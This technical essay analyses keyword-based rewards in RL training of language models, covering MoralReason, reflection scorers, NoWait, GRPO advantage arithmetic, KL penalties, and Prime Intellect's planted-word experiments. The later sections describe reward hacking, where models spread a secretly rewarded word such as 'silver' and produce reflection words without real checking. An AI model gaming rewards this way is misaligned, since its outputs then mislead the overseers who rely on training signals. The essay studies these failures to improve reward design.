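An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, put a reward of this kind into a training run. They wanted a model to decide dilemmas according to a chosen moral framework and to carry that framework over to dilemmas it had not seen. The frameworks were utilitarianism, which looks for the best outcome, deontology, which looks to duties and prohibitions, and virtue ethics, which asks what an action shows about a person's character. They call the method "reasoning-level" reinforcement learning, but the part of the reward that concerns reasoning is a keyword match:

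R_keyword = min(0.3 × n, 2.0)

Here n is the number of words from the framework's list that appear in the reasoning. Each word counts once, so repeating a word adds no reward, and seven different words reach the cap. An and Du added this term because rewards for the decision alone can be too sparse for a model to learn from, and they wanted the reasoning to reflect the framework's language and principles.

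The other part of the reward is for the decision. The model gets 3 points for choosing an action the framework endorses, −1 for one it opposes, and −3 if the choice is unclear. The total is the sum of the two parts.

An and Du argue that the cap prevents superficial alignment, meaning the right keywords followed by the wrong decision. The arithmetic supports them for clear decisions, since a wrong choice with every keyword bonus totals 1 and a right choice with no keywords totals 3. But the cap doesn't ensure that the reasoning is sound. A right choice with seven listed words in one empty sentence earns 5 points, while a right choice after a sound argument that uses none of those words earns 3.

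The keywords also matter more as the decisions improve. An and Du used GRPO with groups of four outputs. If the model makes the favoured choice 90% of the time, all four outputs contain the same choice in about 66% of groups, and then only the keywords can make their rewards differ. One extra keyword can then produce as large an advantage as a right decision, as with the textbook program's bonus for "Therefore".

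An and Du took the dilemmas from MoralChoice, an existing collection, and kept the 680 in which human annotators had disagreed about which of two actions was better. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, then reasoned through each dilemma under each framework and picked an action. Those picks became the labels, so a decision counts as "utilitarian" if it matches what one language model chose when instructed to reason as a utilitarian. In one example, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again. The label is to kill him under utilitarianism and not to kill him under the other two frameworks.

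An and Du used only dilemmas where the frameworks disagreed. Of these 171, they trained on 119 and tested on 50. They first taught Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, to put its reasoning between tags, then trained it in a separate 150-step run for each framework. The test prompts didn't mention any framework.

To measure the results, they calculated how often the model's choices matched each framework's labels, then turned the three figures into shares that add up to 1:

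| Target framework | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The deontological run's score peaked at step 75 and then declined, while the virtue run's score only fell. An and Du suggest that the model already leaned towards virtue ethics, leaving training little to add, but this doesn't explain why the score fell.

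The 0.964 is a softmax score, not the share of dilemmas in which the model made the utilitarian choice. To calculate it, An and Du raised *e* to the power of each figure divided by a constant τ, then divided each result by the total. With τ = 1, a model that matched every utilitarian label and no others would score only 0.58, so τ must have been much smaller, and a small τ turns modest differences in behaviour into large differences in score. They also picked the best score during each run using the same 50 dilemmas on which they report it, which favours scores that were high by chance.

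There may also have been a simpler way to score well than learning utilitarianism, which was to always choose the second action without comparing any outcomes. Across all 680 dilemmas, Claude picked the second action 281 times as a utilitarian and 171 times as a deontologist. The difference of 110 can only come from dilemmas where the frameworks disagreed, so in roughly 110 or more of the 171 disputed dilemmas, the utilitarian choice was the second action and the deontological choice was the first. If the prompts kept that order, a model that always chose the second action would match at least about 64% of the utilitarian labels in the disputed dilemmas and at most about 36% of the deontological ones.

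The training clearly changed what the model chose, but it is much less certain that it changed how the model reasoned, because An and Du define a framework by the actions it endorses and measure success by the actions the model chooses. They didn't grade the reasoning traces or report a run without the keyword reward, so there is no way to tell whether the listed words improved the reasoning, had no effect or made it worse. They acknowledge that keywords may miss moral nuance, and suggest replacing them with measures of meaning or learned evaluators.

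## False positives, misses, and reflection that changes nothing

A keyword scorer for reflection classifies traces by whether the model reconsiders something, based only on the words in the trace. It makes mistakes even when the policy has never been rewarded for using the listed words. A correct classification may also be of little use, because a model can genuinely reconsider a step and still reach the same answer.

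### Two kinds of error

A false positive is credit for a reasoning act that the trace doesn't contain. This trace earns all 0.4 of the example scorer's points for reflection:

> The question is whether the doctor should warn her now or wait for the police. The patient said nothing would make him rethink his plan. There is no need to reconsider a rule that fits the case so well. So the doctor should warn her.

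The false positives include "wait" copied from the question, "rethink" used to describe the patient's state of mind, and "reconsider" after a negation. If all 16 outputs in a group copy "wait", GRPO cancels the error because it compares each output's reward with the group average. If only some outputs restate the question, the scorer rewards them for doing so.

A miss is a real act that the scorer overlooks. Here the model takes back its first idea for a good reason, and scores 0:

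> The doctor may tell her employer as well. No, her employer can't protect her, and telling him would spread the secret further. Only she needs to know.

The scorer would also miss a correction written in symbols, such as "7 × 8 = 54 ✗ 56", or in another language, such as the German "Moment, das stimmt nicht" ("hold on, that isn't right").

A longer keyword list catches more reflection. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), which used keywords to track how often a model revised its own work, counts admissions such as "my mistake" and restarts such as "let me start over", but still describes its list as incomplete. Models also differ in which words they use. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) counted words in the output of 120 models. One of them, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, opened sentences with "but" about 98 times per 1,000 tokens and used "wait" only 0.2 times. Adding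 "but" to the list would catch this model's reconsiderations, but it would also count ordinary contrasts in any model's output.

A model can check its work without using any of the words a keyword scorer looks for. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. At first the model commented on its attempts, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it simply tried one combination after another until one worked. That comment contains none of the example scorer's reflection words, and the later traces contained even less for it to match. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites another training run in which a model learned complex self-correction without ever writing "wait".

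### Why most hits can be wrong

Two figures describe a classifier's errors. Precision is the share of flagged traces that really contain the act, and recall is the share of traces with the act that the classifier flags. Suppose an untrained policy writes 1,000 traces and really rechecks a step in 200 of them. The scorer flags 160 of those 200, plus 240 others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
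|---|---|---|---|
| Rechecks a step | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Doesn't recheck | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Recall is 160/200, or 80%. Precision is 160/400, or 40%, so most of the flags are wrong. The scorer wrongly flags only 30% of the traces without a recheck, but there are four times as many of these as traces with one.

Precision therefore depends on the base rate, which is how common the act is. Suppose the scorer still flags 80% of the traces that include a recheck and 30% of those that don't. If half of 1,000 traces include a recheck, it flags 400 correctly and 150 wrongly, so its precision is 73%. If only 5% do, it flags 40 correctly and 285 wrongly, and its precision is 12%. A designer who validates a word list on hard competition problems, where models recheck a lot, can't assume that it will be as precise on easy questions.

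A scorer with 40% precision still gives some information. In the table, 40% of the flagged traces recheck a step, compared with about 7% of the unflagged ones. Anyone who compares traces before training will find a real correlation between the keywords and rechecking, which makes the scorer look promising.

Now suppose that training puts a listed word into every trace and changes nothing else. The scorer flags all 1,000 traces, but only 200 of them correctly, so its precision falls to 20%. That is the base rate, so a flag no longer gives any information about a trace. Recall rises to 100%, so a designer who watched only recall would think the scorer had improved.

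### What readers find when they check

In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a list of 17 expressions, including "wait", "recheck", "rethink" and "try again", to detect reflection in a small model's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means it had learned by imitating the larger model's traces. "Wait" accounted for about 97.2% of the reflections detected, and the researchers concluded that it was a reliable indicator.

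That figure is neither precision nor recall, because the list itself decides what counts as a detected reflection. It omits any reconsideration phrased in other words and includes every idle "wait". Zhu and colleagues also print an example of spontaneous reflection from the base model, the version before any training on reasoning. The example contains a numbered step headed "Reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences", but its final answer is 2 instead of the correct 504.

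Measuring precision requires someone to read the traces. Kou and colleagues had ten annotators judge uses of "wait" by OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released versions from each stage of its training. The panel judged 2 of 27 uses reflective in text from the version at the end of ordinary pretraining, and 15 of 27 in text from the version after mid-training, a later stage that uses more carefully chosen data. The samples are small, but precision seems to have risen from about 7% to 56%, so no single figure for "wait" would be accurate for both versions.

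Reading traces is slow, so researchers often have another model label them. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) compares reflection keywords with labels from GPT-4o, which looked for four behaviours such as backtracking and verification. The labelling model is also a classifier, so the base rate matters just as much. In a second task, Kou and colleagues' panel looked for sentences that revised an earlier step, and found them in 1.3% of the base model's sentences. A small model used as a judge flagged 26%, so at most one in twenty of its flags can have been right (1.3/26). After reinforcement learning, the panel's figure rose to 15.9%, while this judge's fell to 12.9%, the wrong direction. A second judge, from a different family of models, found a rise from 1.5% to 12.9%, close to the panel's result.

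### Strengthening and suppressing reflection

Even a perfect detector of reflection would make a poor reward if reflection didn't improve answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but that its reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. A model may reflect most on the problems it finds hardest, which would hide a benefit, so comparing answers with and without reflection doesn't settle whether it helps. A more informative test is to change how much a model reflects and measure the effect on its answers.

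Zhu and colleagues did this by altering the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes at each token. They collected the hidden states just before the model wrote "wait", and others at similar tokens where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction *v*. While the model was writing, they changed each hidden state *h* at a chosen layer to

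h + α v⟨h, v⟩

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far *h* already points along *v*. A positive α strengthens reflection and a negative one weakens it. For comparison they also tried "budget forcing", which adds the word "wait" when the model is about to stop, so that it has to go on. The MATH-500 results below give accuracy, with average length in tokens in brackets:

| Model | Unchanged | "Wait" added | Strengthened | Weakened |
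|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 1.5B | 84.1% (4,755) | 85.5% (10,122) | 87.4% (9,458) | 83.2% (3,716) |
| R1-distilled, 7B | 92.7% (3,585) | 93.1% (7,111) | 93.5% (8,959) | 91.2% (2,439) |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 44.8% (1,294) | 46.0% (3,986) | 56.8% (2,671) | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B | 44.0% (1,613) | 40.1% (3,771) | 57.7% (2,887) | not reported |

Strengthening reflection in the two distilled models, which already reflect a great deal, raised accuracy by one to three points and made their answers about twice as long or longer. Weakening it lowered accuracy by one to two points and reduced token use by a fifth to a third. In the other two models, strengthening reflection raised accuracy by 12 points or more. Extra length doesn't explain this gain, since adding "wait" to Llama's output produced longer answers than strengthening did and lowered its accuracy by about four points.

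The direction *v* also differed substantially from the model's internal representation of the word "wait". The benefit seems to come from what happens in the model before it writes the word, which may include detecting a problem. But strengthening *v* did not always help. In the small distilled model, accuracy peaked at a slightly positive α and then declined, and on a science test, strengthening *v* lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score from 16.2% to 14.8%.

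Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, went the other way and banned the words. Their method, NoWait, makes it almost impossible for a model to choose any token containing an expression on a list, which includes "wait", "hmm", "but", "however", "check" and "again". (They had to remove "Ohio" by hand, because it contains "oh".) It involves no training. They tested it on the AIME and on the AMC, an easier American competition:

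| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% to 95.5%, 30% shorter | 73.3% to 71.3%, 16% shorter | 66.7% to 68.0%, 31% shorter |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% to 96.0%, 28% shorter | 70.0% to 69.3%, 26% shorter | 59.3% to 62.7%, 23% shorter |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% to 96.7%, 13% shorter | 81.3% to 83.3%, 16% shorter | 66.7% to 64.4%, 14% shorter |

The two AIME exams each year have 30 questions in total, and each model answered every question five times, so a difference of two percentage points is three answers out of 150. Most of the AIME differences are too small to mean much. The reductions in length are more convincing.

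The ban hurt other models more. Kimi-VL, a vision model, lost about two points on each of three tests that combine images and text, and seven on a fourth, where its output shrank by 60%. The smaller Qwen3 models, which were trained by distillation, lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models had learned the words as part of the structure of a solution and depended on them.

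NoWait tests whether models need reflection words by banning them, and the models kept reflecting without them. On one AMC problem that Wang and colleagues examined, Qwen3-32B without the ban derived essentially the same algebra five times, with phrases such as "let me check again" in between. With the ban, it still discarded a false root and checked its result against both original equations. A keyword scorer would have given the solution with five derivations a higher score.

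### Reflections that only confirm

Much of the text that NoWait removes probably consists of what Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) call self-affirmation reflections in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*. These are passages where the model stops to recheck and confirm a step that was usually already right. They used a large model to find these passages. Its labels matched their own 80.6% of the time, and it had the most difficulty where the trace only repeated a conclusion without a phrase such as "that's correct".

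A model can also confirm a wrong answer. In one of their examples, the task is to count the ways to arrange three maths books and five English books on a shelf if each subject stays together. The model double-checks its work, multiplies 6 × 3! × 5! to get 4,320, and adds "Yes, that's correct." The correct answer is 2 × 3! × 5!, or 1,440, because the two blocks of books can go in only two orders.

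The researchers noticed that models are less confident when they begin such a passage. When a model continued several times from the same point, it sometimes reflected and sometimes carried on with the solution, whereas before other kinds of reflection it reflected almost every time. So the researchers blocked "wait" only where the model gave it a low probability. With a suitable threshold for each model, this cut average length by between 8.4% and 18.7% across five models and four mathematics tests, and changed average accuracy by less than a point. Raising the threshold enough to block more confident uses tended to lower accuracy, presumably because some of those uses were helpful.

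The model's confidence would stop being a useful signal if a designer used this to build a scorer that counts a "wait" only when the model was confident in writing it, because training on that reward would raise the word's probability everywhere.

### Where "wait" comes from

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* shows that, before any reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-V3-Base was already writing "Aha", "wait" and statements that it would verify the problem. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from this model, so reinforcement learning did not introduce "wait", although the word's sudden rise during training made it look like something that reinforcement learning discovers because it is useful.

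Kou and colleagues looked at 18 reinforcement learning runs that rewarded right answers and started from base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 of the 18 runs the word stayed almost absent. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8% to 91.4%, though its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format. It wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. No other reflection phrase on the researchers' list, such as "hold on" or "let me check", replaced "wait".

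Models can pick up the word from training data. OLMo-3 wrote it at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, when its developers added reasoning traces. Of 14 models that did not use the word before training on reasoning traces, 13 used it afterward. Text in a model's context can also prompt it. Zhu and colleagues found that a base model used reflection words in 0.6% of its answers, but in 18.6% of cases when they gave it the opening of a distilled model's trace, cut off just before a "wait".

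If a model already writes "wait", reinforcement learning can make the word more or less common, and accuracy can improve in either case. OLMo-3's developers trained it on mathematics with rewards for right answers, and "wait" went from about 5 to 12.7 per 1,000 tokens while accuracy rose from 52% to 85%. Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own recipe, and the word became slightly rarer. In another experiment, they taught a small mathematics model to begin sentences with "Wait," using 512 correct traces written that way. The model then wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it didn't write the word once in three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

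These models had up to 32 billion parameters and worked on mathematics in English, and one of the 18 runs did adopt the word. Even so, the results show that a rising count is poor evidence of a new ability. Kuaishou's *SRPO* treated its growing number of "aha responses" as a demonstration that the model had developed self-verification. To support that claim, Kuaishou needed to show how often the starting model already used the expressions and whether the checks that followed them caught any errors.

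### Evidence that the habit matters

Gandhi and colleagues give the best reason to think that reflective habits do help a model learn. They trained two models of about the same size on Countdown, rewarding solutions that worked. In a typical puzzle, the model must combine the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32, for example with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The two models started at similar levels, but after 250 training steps Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

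The researchers suspected that Qwen had started with better reasoning habits than Llama. They used GPT-4o-mini to check the traces for four: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, even before training.

To give Llama the same habits, the researchers trained it on Countdown solutions that displayed them, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before starting reinforcement learning. Llama's results then matched Qwen's. One control model learned from traces with the reasoning left empty, and another from traces filled with placeholder tokens to the same length. Both stayed at about 30% to 35%, so extra length alone did not help. Another model, trained on solutions that showed the habits but were all wrong, did as well as the one trained on correct solutions.

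An update can only reinforce behavior the policy already shows occasionally. A model that checks a combination and tries another if it fails will sometimes succeed and earn the reward. The examples only have to get the model to do this occasionally, so examples with wrong solutions can work as well as correct ones.

The experiment doesn't show that designers may as well reward the presence of reflection directly. Gandhi and colleagues changed the model's starting habits but rewarded only working solutions, so training could drop any habit that didn't help. When Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and let the other two fade. A fixed keyword reward would have kept rewarding subgoal phrases, even though setting subgoals didn't help in this game. It would also have penalised Qwen when it began checking solutions without putting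 the checks into words.

Kou and colleagues' experiment with the 512 traces helps to separate the effect of the habit from the effect of the word. In a version that allowed longer answers, one group learned from traces whose sentences opened with "Wait," and another from the same traces with "Next," instead. After reinforcement learning, the first group reached 68.2% and the second 66.6%, so the opening word made little difference.

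*SimpleRL-Zoo* later tracked the four habits during training on general mathematics, but replaced working backwards, which didn't suit its tasks, with enumeration of cases. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer indirect support in *Latent Reward Steering*. They trained a small network to predict from a model's internal states whether its answer would be right. The network learned only from right and wrong answers, without labels for any habit. They then adjusted the model's states whenever the predicted chance of a right answer was low or the model was unsure of its next word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 79.4% to 83.8%, and the adjusted traces showed more verification and changes of course. In a sample of 398 problems from several tests, 17.3% of the answers went from wrong to right and 7.8% from right to wrong.

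### How much one "wait" is worth

Kou and colleagues also measured whether the word still responds to mistakes. They took the opening steps of correct solutions, made copies with one arithmetic error inserted, and let OLMo-3 continue both versions. Then they looked for "wait" in the next two sentences:

| Version of OLMo-3 | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% |
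| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The word "wait" became more closely connected with errors as it became more common, contrary to the prediction, and the trained model was better at reacting to mistakes. But the model also wrote "wait" more often when nothing was wrong. For example, one solution used the word 36 times, including once to observe that "2 is 2/1".

Because 73.7% is about 2.9 times 25.4%, a "wait" from the trained model multiplies the odds of a recent error by about 2.9. If one step in twenty contains an error of this kind, the odds rise from 1:19 to about 2.9:19, a probability of 13%. Roughly seven in eight uses of the word would then follow correct steps. Some of those may begin real checks, since a careful person also checks work that turns out to be right, but a check can improve the answer only if there is an error to fix.

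So the word "wait" in this model's reasoning is modest evidence of a mistake just before it, but not evidence that the final answer is right. It is evidence of a mistake only for arithmetic slips in this version of the model, which was trained with rewards for right answers and not for using the word.

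## How reinforcement learning finds and amplifies the rewarded words

When a designer starts to reward a word such as "wait", how fast the word spreads depends mostly on how often the model already wrote it and on what else the reward measures. A short calculation for a single word shows how a small keyword bonus can dominate a training run. It also helps explain why a correlation between the word and good reasoning, found before training, gives little protection.

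### How one rewarded word grows

Suppose a trace contains "wait" with probability p, and earns a reward of w if it does and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then wp, so a trace with the word scores w(1 − p) above the average and a trace without it scores wp below.

It is easiest to follow the word's log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)). This is 0 when half the traces contain the word and about −6.4 when 0.16% of them do. Each trace pushes z by its advantage multiplied by the rate at which the logarithm of its probability rises with z. That rate is 1 − p for a trace with the word and −p for a trace without it. Averaged over both kinds of trace, the push is

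p · w(1 − p) · (1 − p) + (1 − p) · (−wp) · (−p) = w · p(1 − p)

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the reward, w√(p(1 − p)). The push then becomes √(p(1 − p)), which does not depend on the reward's size, w.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the push in this way for right and wrong answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves an exact version for a single group. If k of the G outputs earn the reward, the strength of the update equals the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives its square. The algebra is the same for any yes-or-no feature, including the presence of a word.

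| Traces with the word | Push without the division | Push with the division | Groups of 16 that teach nothing about the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 0.0016 | 0.04 | 97% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 85% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 19% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | Almost none |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 19% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 85% |

A group of 16 outputs gives no training signal about the word if all of them contain it or none do. If each output contains the word with probability p, this happens with probability p^16 + (1 − p)^16. A rare word becomes more frequent slowly at first, because most groups contain no example of it. The signal is strongest when half the outputs contain the word, and it weakens as the word spreads to nearly all of them.

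The figures for GRPO's push assume very large groups. In groups of 16, the average push on a word that appears in 0.16% of responses is only about 0.006. With a one-point reward, that is still about four times what it would be if GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the ratio grows as the reward shrinks.

Rad and colleagues compare the process to natural selection, in which variants with above-average fitness spread. A variant must exist before it can spread, so a reward for "wait" can't affect a model that never writes "wait" during training. But language models give almost every word some probability, and training runs sample many outputs, so the word is likely to appear.

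### When a tiny bonus decides the update

Designers often add a keyword bonus to a reward for right answers. How much the bonus matters then depends on the other outputs in the group. In the groups below, a right answer earns 1 point, and one output earns a bonus for containing the word:

| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All right, bonus of 0.1 | 1.1, 1, 1, 1 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
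| All right, bonus of 0.001 | 1.001, 1, 1, 1 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Two right, bonus of 0.1 to a right answer | 1.1, 1, 0, 0 | +1.09, +0.90, −1.00, −1.00 |
| Two right, bonus of 0.1 to a wrong answer | 1, 1, 0.1, 0 | +1.00, +1.00, −0.89, −1.10 |

When all four answers are right, a bonus of any size determines every advantage, as the textbook program's bonus for "Therefore" did among wrong answers. (Programs often add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.0001, the bonus of 0.001 would give an advantage of 1.41.) When the answers are mixed, correctness mostly determines the advantages, and the word shifts them by only about 0.1.

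Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, note the same effect in their own method. They trained a small model on 30 competition problems without an answer key, treating the most common answer in each group as correct. Among the outputs with that answer, they adjusted the reward by at most 0.05 according to a measure such as the model's confidence. In groups where every answer agreed, the weight on this adjustment approximately cancelled out. The adjustment raised average accuracy on four tests by about two points, so amplifying whatever happens to separate the outputs isn't harmful in itself.

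Such groups are common. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong. The answer check would score every response in those groups the same, so it could not counteract a keyword bonus. The share of such groups grows once a model has mastered most of its training questions. On an ethics question with no answer check, a keyword reward used alone determines which responses are reinforced in every group where the scores differ.

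One remedy is to drop the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes how the division magnifies very small reward differences "into values of order one". In that paper, dropping it improved quality and diversity when the reward was a noisy score with many possible values, and made little difference when the reward was sparse and reliable. In the groups above where every answer is correct, the output with the word would have an advantage of 0.075 with the larger bonus and 0.00075 with the smaller one, so the size of the advantage would again depend on the weight the designer chose.

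Another method, DAPO, discards groups whose rewards are all equal. Whether this helps depends on which reward the filter uses. If it uses the total, a keyword bonus makes the rewards unequal and keeps the group in training, whereas a filter that uses only correctness removes the group.

### What a penalty for change can prevent

Many training schemes subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from the starting model, usually measured by KL divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for an output to the starting model's, averaged over the new model's outputs.

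With a weight of β on this penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of every trace by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the only reward is w for containing a word, this multiplies the odds that a trace contains the word by exp(w/β).

Suppose a word occurs in 0.16% of traces, with w = 1 and β = 0.1. The reward multiplies its odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, which raises them from 0.0016 to about 35, a probability of 97%. With β = 0.2 the word would appear in 19% of traces, and with β = 1 in 0.4%. A penalty can therefore keep a word rare, but if the designer sets it slightly too low, the word may become nearly universal.

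The penalty is weak here because adding a word increases KL divergence only slightly. If a policy always includes the word and otherwise writes as before, its KL divergence from the starting model is ln(1/0.0016), or about 6.4, for the whole trace, regardless of its length. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.64 points, which is less than the 1-point reward for the word. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, make the general point that a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter a model's behaviour with little KL divergence.

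These figures apply to a plain reward. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out what happens with GRPO's division, for a reward that is either 0 or 1. Each round multiplies the starting odds by roughly

exp(1 / (β√(p(1 − p))))

where p is the current share of outputs that earn the reward. Since √(p(1 − p)) is never more than one half, the multiplier is at least about exp(2/β), which for β = 0.1 is nearly 500 million. Because w cancels out, reducing the bonus doesn't make the penalty any more effective when the bonus is all that separates the outputs. Mroueh assumes that every round finds the best policy exactly, and real updates only take a step towards it, so the formula describes where training is heading rather than how fast it gets there.

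### Planted keywords in a small model

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports experiments that let readers watch a rewarded word spread. Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted training for language models, published them in May 2026. Its researchers chose an arbitrary word, such as "silver", and rewarded outputs that contained it without telling the model, Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct. In most runs the prompts asked for short pieces of prose that met a list of checkable requirements, such as five sentences, no commas and at least two uses of "energy". The tasks did not involve reasoning traces. The reward was

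(1 − h) × visible + h × hidden

Here "visible" is the score for the stated requirements, "hidden" is 1 if the planted word occurs and 0 otherwise, and h is the weight on the hidden part. Each run had 100 steps and a batch size of 128. The company puts the cost at $0.64 and the computing time at half an hour.

#### Rare words

In one experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest with no other requirements. The researchers ran a separate training run for each of six words:

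| Word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half had it | Steps by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 7 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 33 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 41 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 | 57 |

The last column comes from Rad and colleagues' growth equation, not from Prime Intellect. Under that equation, the time a word needs to reach a share of one half is proportional to (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)), where p is its starting share. The result for "midnight" sets the scale for the figures. The formula predicts the right order but has the rarest words spreading too quickly, probably because it assumes very large groups and so ignores groups that contain no example of the word.

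Prime Intellect describes the relationship as flattening below 1%, but it appears to steepen in the company's own numbers. Each halving of the starting share adds about three steps between "forgotten" and "midnight", and roughly 25 between "midnight" and "Tuesday".

The starting shares of the rarest words are also uncertain. All the percentages fit counts out of 640 stories, which would mean that "Tuesday" occurred in one story, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. But the main finding doesn't depend on the exact order of these words. "Tuesday" has no obvious place in an ancient forest, and its rarity delayed its spread, but by step 100 it was in 47.7% of the stories.

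Zhu and colleagues found reflection words in 0.6% of a base model's answers, which is close to the starting share of "ocean". The tasks and settings differ, so the table can't be used to estimate the number of steps for "wait". But a model that rarely writes the word may still learn to exploit it.

Rewarding a word also changed the text around it. When "Tuesday" was the target, the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, "seven" by 12 and "river" by 10, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The model shifted from atmospheric fairy tales to more specific adventure stories, where a day of the week fits better. Rewarding "copper" caused almost no such change, since a forest story can easily include a copper key. GRPO gives the same advantage to every token in an output, so it also reinforces anything that tends to accompany the rewarded word. A reward for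 "wait" could likewise favour the kinds of trace in which "wait" fits most easily, even if other kinds are better.

#### Easy and hard tasks

The researchers also kept the planted word and the prompts the same and varied how the program scored the stated requirements:

| How the visible score worked | What happened to it | Steps until half had the word |
|---|---|---|
| Every requirement had to be met | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
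| Only the easiest requirement counted | At 1 from the start | 47 |
| Meeting any one requirement was enough | At 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the visible score stayed near its maximum or minimum. Outputs then earned nearly equal visible scores, as in the all-right groups above, so the planted word determined most of the advantages. When outputs differed in how many requirements they met, the visible score had more influence on the advantages. Prime Intellect concludes that tasks of moderate difficulty resist this kind of hacking best. The results fit the way advantages are calculated, but the company reports only one figure for each setting, so some of the smaller differences between settings may be due to chance.

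The researchers tried to make the hack harder by requiring that no word contain the letter "v", which rules out "silver", but this made the problem worse. Many ordinary words also contain a "v", so the model struggled to raise its visible score. Once that score stopped improving, the model could gain only from the hidden reward, and it wrote "silver" anyway. Before adding a rule to stop a hack, a designer should therefore check that the model can still make progress on the real task.

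#### Instructions that backfired

Telling the model what to avoid didn't work either. The researchers repeated the "silver" experiment with different system messages, on the 1B model and on a 3B model from the same family:

| System message | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Step 64 | Step 66 |
| Do not write about metals or metallic colours | Step 41 | Step 53 |
| You may optimise for any scoring patterns | Step 51 | Not within 100 steps |

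The figures give the step at which "silver" took off. The prohibition made it take off earlier in both models. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made metal words more likely, and that small models handle "do not" poorly. This would raise p before training begins, and the growth formula predicts that a higher starting p brings an earlier takeoff. The permission message had opposite effects in the two models, which looks more like noise than a difference between them. We can infer little from these results about larger models, which follow prohibitions better.

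#### The variance peak

While "silver" was rare, the hidden reward hardly varied within groups. The variance rose as the word spread, then fell sharply once nearly every output contained it. In every run where the word took off, the variance peaked within two steps of takeoff, when between 34% and 58% of outputs contained "silver".

The variance of a yes-or-no reward peaks near takeoff almost by definition. The variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of outputs containing the word, so it is largest when p is one half, and the researchers defined takeoff as the point where p passes one half and stays there. The peak is therefore a poor early warning, because by then a third or more of the outputs already contain the word. Someone monitoring a run would do better to plot the log-odds of each rewarded word. A rise from 0.16% to 1.6% is barely visible on an ordinary chart, but it covers more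 than a third of the distance to one half in log-odds.

### Why an earlier correlation breaks

A designer usually has some reason to reward a word. In the invented sample of 1,000 traces used earlier to illustrate precision, 40% of the traces with a listed word actually rechecked a step, compared with about 7% of those without one. The effect of training on this correlation depends on how training makes the word more common.

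Suppose training only changes how often the model writes each kind of trace it already writes. Traces with a listed word replace the others, and their proportions relative to each other stay the same. The share of all traces that really recheck a step then doubles from 20% to 40%, which is a success for the keyword reward.

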